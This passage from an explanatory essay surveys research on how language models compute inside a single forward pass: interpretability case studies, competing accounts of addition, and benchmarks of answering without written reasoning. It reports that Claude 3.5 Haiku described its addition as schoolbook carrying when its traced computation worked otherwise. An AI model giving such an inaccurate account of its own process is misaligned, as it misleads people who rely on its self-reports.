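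If the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues took the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A stored link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so the model must have a step that maps a state to its capital and works for more than one state.

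The researchers also tried a medical question that doesn't name the disease. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and the question is which other symptom to check for. The model answered with visual disturbances, a sign of the pregnancy complication preeclampsia. Features for preeclampsia were active during the pass, and features for other possible diagnoses, such as gallbladder disease, were active more weakly. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model answered with decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder disease.

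Another medical example was less clear. For a man with swollen ankles and worsening shortness of breath, the model suggested asking about chest pain, which helps distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery. But Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two diagnoses.

### An exact sum from a rough estimate

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit using a memorised fact that most people also know, that adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5.

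Neither path is enough alone, since the estimate is off by 3 and many numbers end in 5. But numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so only one of them, 95, is within five of 92. As long as the estimate is off by less than five, the last digit is enough to correct it. So a pass can use approximations and still produce an exact answer.

The model also uses the memorised fact about 6 and 9 when the text doesn't mention a sum. The same feature is active when the model predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

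The model can also use a sum without stating it. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 raise the score of 9. Other features detect that a multiplication follows, so the model also uses the 9 in a further step and answers 27.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and added the tens. The researchers traced the pass that had produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before. The schoolbook method is a sound justification of the answer, but it isn't how the model reached it. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add in a separate process.

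### Planning a rhyme

A model that produces one token at a time can still look further ahead than the next token. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. The "rabbit" features also helped to select the word "like", which prepares for the comparison. The researchers had expected the model to start the second line without a plan and look for a rhyme when it reached the end.

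The researchers tested this by adding features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases the model ended the line with the new word, and the rest of the line usually led up to it. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, adding the same kind of feature at any other token had no effect. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

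One pass can therefore prepare text that the model won't write until several passes later. The plan doesn't need to appear in the token that the pass produces, because later passes can read it from the vectors at the line break. The chess transformer that lost track of its checkmate had no such record of its plan.

### Known and unknown names

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented or at least obscure name, it replies with an apology that it can't find a record of him. The graphs suggest that the model declines by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar people and topics switch it off. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model answered with an apparently random sport, sometimes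 chess.

This gives the model some information about whether it can answer a question, but the information is more about the name than the answer. When the model was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the researcher who compared language models to System 1, it named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, even though the model couldn't correctly name one of his papers. Suppressing those features made the model decline to answer. A person can make the same mistake when a familiar topic makes them feel sure they know the answer.

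The explanation is incomplete. Activating the features for unknown names did not make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

### The dispute over addition

Other researchers have studied addition in open models, whose weights anyone can download, and their descriptions seem to conflict. Some found a method based on rotation, some a collection of rules of thumb, and others a separate process for each digit.

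Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue for rotation. On a dial with ten numbers, one can add 6 and 9 by starting at 6 and turning the hand nine places. It stops at 5, the last digit of 15. They found that three models with six to eight billion weights represent numbers on several such dials at once. This is what the dials would show for 36 + 59:

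| Numbers on the dial | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | What this shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is about 95 |

The dial with 100 numbers would be enough if the model could read it exactly. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the dial with two numbers, neighbouring numbers are 180 degrees apart, which makes it easy to rule out 94 and 96. The models also represent each number by a value that grows steadily with its size. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a helix, because a line and a circle together make the shape of a spiral staircase.

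They tested whether the models use the helix. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, they took prompts with a wrong first number and inserted a vector for the right one, rebuilt from only nine values of the helix. At the best layer, this had 86% as much effect in restoring the correct answer as inserting the original vector. The helix did less well on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, where a generic summary of the original vector had a larger effect, so the models' representations of numbers probably have some further structure.

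Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised sums. They studied all four basic operations in four models, including the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's open model Llama 3. For 226 − 68, one neuron that responds to any subtraction with a result between 150 and 180 raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and each slightly raises the score of 158. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce the right answers. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to a simple rule of this kind.

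Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. While a model worked on 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of its units neurons with the same neurons' activity during 261 + 512 = 773. The model then answered 573, which has the units digit of the second sum and the other digits of the first. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions when the target was the units digit, 33% when it was the tens digit and 68.5% when it was the hundreds digit. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

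These sums contained no carries, so the digits didn't depend on one another. Baeumel and colleagues therefore also swapped in units activity from sums with a carry. The units digit changed as before, but the tens digit usually didn't go up by one, so the model seems to work out carries elsewhere.

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, examined where different kinds of information appear in the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Probes could recognise the form of a sum by about layer 14 and detect carries almost perfectly by layer 19. They could read all the digits of the result reliably only after layer 28. The correct answer first became the most probable token between layers 23 and 31. Yan also reports that probes could identify the whole sum by layer 19, but each of these probes only had to distinguish ten neighbouring results, such as 500 to 509, which requires only the last digit.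 A probe can show that a layer contains information, but not that the model uses it.

### Do these findings conflict?

The findings are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. A neuron that responds to even sums follows a simple rule, but it is also part of the dial with two numbers and helps determine the units digit. Baeumel and colleagues looked for simple rules among the neurons they had grouped by digit and found that the rules usually matched the digit. For instance, a neuron for even results was in the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. They suggest that at least some of the heuristics are parts of the digit circuits, though they checked only a small sample.

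Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, provide the best evidence for a connection between neurons and rotations. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model represents months on a circle of twelve, so it could simply have moved six places round it. Instead it treated August as 8, calculated 6 + 8 = 14, and then converted 14 to February. When the researchers took the result for August and inserted it into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. (Sometimes it answered 114, perhaps because sums of months never need a hundreds digit.)

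The model used the same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, for calculations with months, weekdays and hours and for ordinary sums. Switching them off reduced accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, and each group calculates the remainder when the sum is divided by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. One neuron is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and another when two even numbers make an even sum. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two, probability shifted from the right answer to the numbers next to it, as one would expect if the model could no longer calculate whether the sum was odd or even.

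So the same neurons can be described individually by simple rules and collectively as a rotation. The result on carries fits this too. The slower dials include the carry, because the hand for 36 + 59 moves past 90 without a separate carrying step. Replacing only the units neurons would leave those dials unchanged. This interpretation still needs a direct test.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found neurons for the units digit and the tens digit of a sum in the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Anthropic had found the same kinds of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku by studying a substitute model. Because the 2026 paper examined Llama's own neurons, those features can't simply be a product of Anthropic's substitute.

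Studies disagree about how many neurons are involved. Baeumel and colleagues identified groups that include about 60% of the feed-forward neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B, compared with 1.5% for Nikankin and colleagues. The larger figure counts neurons whose activity distinguishes digits, and many of these may carry information without contributing much to the answer. A rotation method also doesn't guarantee correct answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-J both use one, but on sums of two numbers below 100, Llama 3.1 8B was right 98% of the time and GPT-J only 80.5%.

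These models are small by the standards of 2026. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 showed similar patterns, but digit swaps worked about half as often. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) concede that nobody can fully reconstruct how the largest models work. They treat the smaller models as proof that transformers can form such methods, and cite evidence that larger models, if anything, generalise better.

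### Three tiers of understanding

Philosophers who think understanding requires an internal structure that matches the subject need a way to judge findings like these. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) also takes understanding to be a grasp of connections, and distinguishes three tiers of it, each of which depends on a different kind of structure in the model.

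Conceptual understanding requires features that connect different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, has a feature that responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. When researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Lindsey and colleagues found similar features for more abstract ideas. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and replaced the features for small size with features for heat taken from an English prompt. The model then gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.

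The factual tier, which Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding, requires a model to connect features in ways that correspond to facts. A model has it if features for Michael Jordan activate features for basketball, or if features for Texas help activate features for Austin. Some of these connections have to change as a situation changes, as they do in a model that tracks the positions of pieces on a board.

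Principled understanding requires a compact method that replaces many separate facts. The standard example is a small network that researchers trained to add numbers on a scale that returns to zero after a certain point, like hours on a clock. At first it memorised the sums in its training data, something like a look-up table, and failed on new ones. One researcher then left the training running during a holiday, and by the end the network was accurate on sums it had never seen and had become simpler internally. Other researchers later found that it represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation, on several circles at once, which is closer to using an equation.

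The network only did addition, so it doesn't show that a general language model would learn such a method. The Llama results are better evidence, because that model learned from ordinary text and uses one addition method for dates, times and plain numbers. Claude's addition is harder to classify. Its last-digit path relies on memorised facts, but these cover only a hundred pairs of digits and apply to numbers of any length.

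### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz think that lower tiers stay in use alongside higher ones. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin both through Texas and directly, in the same pass. In their 2026 paper they call this polyphony, after novels with many independent voices, and argue that it makes the usual ways of judging understanding unreliable. If a pupil adds whenever a problem contains the word "more", a teacher has good reason to doubt that the pupil understands the problem. But in a model, a crude rule may be one part of a sound method, as the rough path is for 36 + 59. Beckmann and Queloz say that anyone who concludes from such a rule that the model doesn't understand commits the "heuristic exclusion fallacy".

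The design of transformers makes this mixture likely. Each layer adds its results to the vector, so conflicting results can remain side by side until the end. A model may also have several complete methods for one task. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task on its own, penalising the reuse of connections each time. They found several such sets with little overlap. If one sound method is inactive, the model may still be using another.

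This is a strong reply to anyone who sees a single pass as one quick reflex, but it also makes the claim that a model understands harder to refute. If neither a crude rule nor an inactive method counts against understanding, some other finding must. For Queloz and Beckmann, that finding is that no sound method determined the answer.

### Why a representation is not enough

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still deny that they show understanding. Any system that predicts text well will contain quantities that vary with the things the text describes, but those quantities need not represent the things. Beckmann and Queloz accept this but reply that a feature represents something only if the model uses it in a way that explains its success, and the California swap is evidence of such use. Whether such use is also enough for meaning depends on whether text can connect words to the world.

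Even a correct representation may fail to determine the answer. Because the taxi model's predictions implied impossible streets, the researchers who trained it concluded that it had no accurate map of Manhattan. Queloz and Beckmann report that they and a colleague have since recovered an accurate map from its internal activity. On journeys unlike those in its training, the model represented its position on the map too weakly and sometimes continued from the wrong intersection. The earlier researchers were right that the model could not be trusted on detours, but they wrongly attributed this to the lack of an accurate map.

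In other cases a model has a sound method, but an unsound one determines its answer. Queloz and Beckmann cite work on models that contain a circuit for judging whether a syllogism is valid. When the premises are absurd, mechanisms that respond to their content can outweigh this circuit. On a task with brackets, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. A model can also be accurate without using a sound method. A version of GPT-2 classified film reviews accurately, but it relied on the names of actors who tended to appear in good or bad ones. Replacing a name often reversed the classification.

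Llama 3.1 8B often failed questions about months when the number of months was large, such as which month is twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues took the intermediate results from questions it had answered incorrectly and inserted them into addition problems. In 63% of these tests, the model produced the correct sum, which is 30 in the October example. In those cases, it had done the original addition correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month, such as 30 into June.

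## How much can a model get right without writing anything down?

To find out how hard questions can get before a model's direct answers go wrong, researchers make it answer immediately and count how often it is right. Looking at the mechanisms inside the model doesn't show this, because a method that works for one sum may fail on the next.

### Competition problems with no working

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gave 907 fairly easy competition problems to Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American competition for middle-school pupils, and most of the rest came from Hungarian high-school competitions. Greenblatt showed the model ten sample problems with only their answers, told it not to explain its own answers, and began its reply with "Answer:" so that it had to continue with the number.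 The model got 45% of the problems right this way, and 90.6% when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a selective American exam for high-school students. When the prompt stated the problem five times, Opus 4.5 got about half of the 3.5-minute problems right without writing out any reasoning. Greenblatt finds that this halfway point had been doubling about every nine months. The times are rough because they are the model's estimates, not measurements of students.

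One problem the model solved was to find how many ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, the next has three, and the last two have only each other, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. One problem it failed was to find how many three-digit palindromes, such as 363, are multiples of 11. One way to solve this is to go through the nine possible outer digits and find the palindromes for which twice the outer digit minus the middle digit is 0 or 11. There are eight. The octopus problem reduces to one short product, which is also a standard result about pairing eight things. The palindrome problem seems to need a search and a count, which may be why the model got it wrong.

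### Could it have remembered the answers?

Greenblatt first tried better-known collections, including past AIME papers. Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of those problems correctly without writing out any working, and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. Accuracy falls as problems get harder unless the answers have been memorised, so he dropped these collections and put together the new set.

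On the new set, accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty rose and was similar across sources, including about 40 problems from a competition held after the model's training data ended. Greenblatt thinks most of the older problems are probably in the training data, but usually not next to their answers.

A second test avoids the worry almost entirely. Greenblatt had a program generate 3,000 random expressions with five to seven operations each, such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means "divide and round down". Five of the six operations here must be done in sequence, giving −805, −27, 1,836, −1,901 and finally 2,034. Very probably nobody had written this expression down before, and a rough estimate would almost never give the exact number. Opus 4.5 answered 46% of such expressions correctly.

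### Repeating the problem, or adding nothing

Stating each competition problem five times raised the score from 45% to 51%. Irrelevant text, which researchers call filler, also helped. Following the problem with the numbers from 1 to 300 raised the score to 51%, as did 300 words of dummy Latin, and rows of dots raised it to 50%. The gains are small, but the comparison uses the same problems each time, so chance would produce a gain this large less than once in a million attempts. On the random expressions, ten copies of the problem raised the score to 60%.

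Weaker models gained little or nothing:

| Model | Problem stated once | Stated five times | Followed by 1 to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.3% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |

The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, whose score rose from 19.2% to 21.9% when the problem appeared five times. GPT-5.1 came out a year and a half later and shows no gain, so release date doesn't determine whether a model benefits. Greenblatt suspects that once models pass some threshold of ability, repeating the problem raises their scores by a roughly constant amount.

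Before these results, filler seemed useless to ordinary models. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with it, and asked whether transformers could use it at all. They trained a tiny four-layer transformer with 34 million weights to decide whether a list of two-digit entries contains three whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in each column. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because both columns add up to 10. Without filler, the transformer failed on longer lists, but with dots between the list and the answer, it was always right. At each dot, the model can add one pair of entries, then use a later layer to look for a third that completes the set. At the answer position, it can check whether it found a match at any dot.

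The transformer learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions made up of the same independent pair sums. Solutions in which each step depended on earlier results didn't teach it to do this, and most solutions written by people are like that. This may explain why early language models couldn't use filler, but it makes later models' ability to use it more surprising, since nobody is known to have trained them for it.

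### More room but no more steps

Like any longer prompt, filler gives every layer more vectors to work with but adds no serial depth. With 300 numbers after the question, the model still begins its answer after one pass. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, a post on an online forum, compares filler to making the layers larger and a chain of thought to adding layers. Pfau and colleagues make the same point in terms of circuits, arguing that a fixed-depth transformer with any polynomial amount of filler can still solve only problems in TC0.

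Filler helps even with an expression that needs five operations in a row. A reply to the forum post suggests that sharing an operation among several positions might reduce the number of layers it takes, for example from six to three. More operations would then fit into the same number of layers, although each would still have to wait for the one before. Repeating the problem may have a further benefit, because every word in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first. In a single copy, the mask prevents the first words from drawing on the last ones.

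*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute at filler positions. One task was a chain of small equations, such as "if *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21, what is 3*da* − 79?", usually with more equations in between. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. The researchers decoded the vectors with the logit lens. Without filler, the intermediate values all appeared at the answer position, with earlier steps in lower layers and later steps in higher ones. With 25 dots as filler, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. So filler gives a single pass more space, but the computation doesn't much resemble an unwritten chain of thought.

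### Does filler only make the model try harder?

For Opus 4.5 at least, the gain came from the extra tokens rather than the wording of the prompt. A reader of Greenblatt's post had suggested that the tokens might have no effect, and that the phrase "extra space to process the problem" might simply signal that a correct answer matters, since models are sensitive to such hints. Greenblatt tested this by promising the model filler and then leaving it out. The model scored 45.8%, almost the same as without the promise. It scored 50.4% with the filler but no explanation, and 51.1% when the prompt called the filler numbers "distractor tokens".

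Brauer and colleagues found that filler placed before the question didn't help on their tasks, as one would expect if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question. They also replaced the keys and values that DeepSeek V3 had stored at the dots for one set of equations with those from another set, which had the same arithmetic but a different middle value. This changed the answer in 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the answer to the other question. Most of the changed answers matched neither question, so the swap was often disruptive, but the 6% are hard to explain if the dots only encourage effort.

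The rival explanation fits some other models better. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with up to 17 kinds of filler. On multiplication problems without sample solutions, the open model Qwen3-235B still gained when the researchers stopped the filler positions from attending to the question. Those positions can't have been working on the question, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model spread its attention. Its successor, Qwen3.5-397B, abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length when the filler was a list of animals or colours, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. An improvement with filler is therefore not enough to show hidden calculation without a control like Greenblatt's or a transplant like Brauer's.

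### Chaining remembered facts

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to recall one fact and use it to find another. Researchers call each step a hop. In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that by 2026 models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps. His test was to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each got it right in all 128 attempts.

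That question is relatively easy because a model can recall both numbers at the same time and then add them. In a true chain, the second fact depends on the first, as in "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium)?" Earlier tests of such chains were hard to interpret because models could sometimes guess the answer or had seen the two ends of the chain together. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) linked facts that rarely occur together and chose question types for which the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

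| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best of three prompts | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

With four hops, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Google doesn't let users turn off Gemini's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and estimated a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the figures.

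Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the individual facts right and, with written reasoning, 96.8% of the chains, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures. The order of the layers probably matters more. To say when Barack Obama's wife was born, a model has to identify Michelle Obama before it reaches the layers that hold her date of birth. Brauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which inserting a vector from a late layer into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. The models had apparently found the first fact too late to look up the second. Writing down "Michelle Obama" solves this problem because the name then goes through every layer again.

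Following the chain itself seems to be less of an obstacle. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 followed two- and three-hop chains perfectly, and four-hop chains more than 75% of the time.

### The models of 2026

In September 2026, Rohan Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 questions of this kind. A group of four shows how accuracy changes with length. Each asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor gave his name to the airport of a capital city, and each version describes that city less directly than the one before:

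| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani had suspected that Astra's high scores on published problems came from training on them, but changed his mind because he had made up many of these questions himself. He now leans towards explaining the scores by looped layers, which the press has reported. If the vectors go through some layers twice, a fact that the model finds too late the first time through can still lead it to another fact the second time. This fits the explanation based on the order of layers, but nobody outside OpenAI can test it on Astra. The comparison is also informal, with 20 or 50 attempts per question.

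*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports the model's results on 897 of Greenblatt's competition problems. Astra has no setting without reasoning, so the testers set its effort to low and told it to put the answer in the first token. OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens. Astra got 77% right, and nearly 90% when the numbers from 1 to 500 followed the problem. Less than nine months earlier, Opus 4.5 had needed thousands of tokens of written reasoning to reach 90.6%.

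The testers estimate that Astra is right about half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is much less reliable than the scores it is based on. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, so the testers added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that it would fail them all. Without these, the estimate was several hours, with no upper limit.

Astra still did badly on some puzzles that people solve in a few minutes. It scored 31% on sudoku and 15% on kenken, a similar puzzle that also involves arithmetic. People usually solve these by filling in one number, seeing what follows, and going back if it leads to a contradiction, which a model has little opportunity to do when it answers directly.

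### Exact answers and near misses

Many direct answers are exact, rather than the plausible estimates one might expect from a gut reaction. Baherwani and colleagues asked models to multiply two four-digit numbers. Kimi K2.5 got 92% of the products exactly right, and Qwen3.5-397B got between 91% and 99%, depending on where it ran. Writing a seven- or eight-digit product usually takes several tokens, but the extra tokens hardly help because the model has to write the leading digits first, and these can depend on carries from the right.

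Other direct answers do look like estimates. Greenblatt asked Gemini 3 Pro to recall six numbers and add them. A typical total was 288, and the model's answer was within 10 of the correct one 75% of the time.

A single forward pass can therefore calculate exactly, estimate or fail, depending on the task and the model, so it is wrong to say that a single pass can only guess. But for any given model, direct answers get worse as the number of steps that must be done in sequence increases, even when the model knows every fact involved. People can still call direct answers intuition because they come without visible working, but that label is a poor reason to deny that a model knows the answer when it gets nine out of ten four-digit multiplications exactly right.

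## What do reasoning models gain by working through a problem in text?

Written reasoning helps most with questions that need several steps in sequence, and much less with questions that mainly need a fact. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested three fairly small open models from 2024 on five standard sets of questions, both with and without written steps. On most of the sets, direct answers were limited to 32 tokens, which left little room for working, while step-by-step answers could run to 2,048. Each cell shows the accuracy of direct answers, followed by the accuracy with written steps.

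| Questions | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 23.1% → 91.1% | 13.8% → 73.6% | 39.9% → 93.8% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 16.8% → 84.3% | 4.7% → 63.3% | 31.9% → 87.3% |
| General and professional knowledge (MMLU) | 74.1% → 78.7% | 68.8% → 71.3% | 82.0% → 84.4% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 90.5% → 90.5% | 82.2% → 85.5% | 94.5% → 95.2% |
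| Short programs (HumanEval) | 74.4% → 45.7% | 51.8% → 61.0% | 62.2% → 85.4% |

Within a set of questions, the accuracy of direct answers fell steadily as the number of dependent steps rose, while accuracy with written steps stayed about the same. Even the small gains on MMLU may come mostly from arithmetic. Kurtulush cites an analysis by Sprague and colleagues that found 95% of the improvement on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. The science result is harder to interpret because the models may have seen those questions in training and could have recalled the answers without working them out. For the programs, direct answers could have 256 tokens, enough to write the whole function, so they were not really direct. The smallest model did much worse when it had to reason first.

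A comparison like this works only if the models give their direct answers without first writing out their reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) looked at 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them, nothing prevented the models from doing so. Many models write out their reasoning even when told not to, so the researchers also forced direct answers by writing the opening of the answer themselves and stopping the model after 16 more tokens.

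The difference was largest among strong models. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, was the most accurate of 36 models on maths. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy on competition problems by only 2.7 points over asking for the answer alone, but by 16.0 points over a forced answer. When asked for the answer alone, it still wrote long answers to 79% of the problems. Summers-Stay was therefore right to doubt that switching off a model's reasoning mode restricts it to answering in one step. On HotpotQA, where a question combines facts from several Wikipedia passages, the median gain from step-by-step reasoning across models was only 0.7 points.

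In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the models of late 2026. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four close variants. From six attempts at each question, they estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship model, from high to low, its score on maths and symbol puzzles fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. Its score on questions about pictures fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Further reasoning is unlikely to help if a model has misread which way an arrow points.

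Even a little reasoning also improved scores substantially. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a smaller model, scored 8.0% with no reasoning tokens and 44.7% at high effort, and low effort provided 78% of that improvement. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 204 reasoning tokens per answer. Gemini 4 Hydrogen averaged 13,775 and ranked tenth, although companies count these tokens differently.

### Storing, checking and trying again

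Writing out a calculation stores its intermediate results. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, give the example of 7 × 26. A model can write that 7 × 2 is 14, 14 × 10 is 140, 7 × 6 is 42, and 140 + 42 is 182. It needs to have learned only single-digit multiplication, multiplication by 10 and addition, and it may never have seen a single digit multiplied by a two-digit number. Text therefore gives a model more steps and lets it apply familiar ones to an unfamiliar problem. But text also stores mistakes. If the model writes that 7 × 6 is 48, it will answer 188 even if every other step is correct. Zhang and colleagues show that, depending on the problem, such errors may stay small or grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

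Checking can catch some of these errors, and it is often easier than finding an answer. Most people would need some time to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. But if someone suggests 83 and 97, one multiplication confirms that they work. Reasoning models take advantage of this when they test a guess in writing. In the puzzle about two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21, a failed check led the model to try another pair.

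Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* describes a much longer case of going back and trying again, from August 2026, when Claude was working on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. One copy of the model gave another an idea to develop. The second copy worked for three and a half hours, found that the idea did not work, and then used the same mathematical object in a different way to reach a result its instructions had not suggested. According to Anthropic, Claude was sceptical of the project's result at first and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians did so.

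More attempts don't always help. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, recorded where right and wrong solutions to puzzles appeared in the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, it tried wrong solutions before finding the right one. On the hardest puzzles, it often settled on an early mistake and spent the rest of its reasoning on it.

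### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, attracted attention for a more dramatic result. They gave models four kinds of puzzle that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. In another puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

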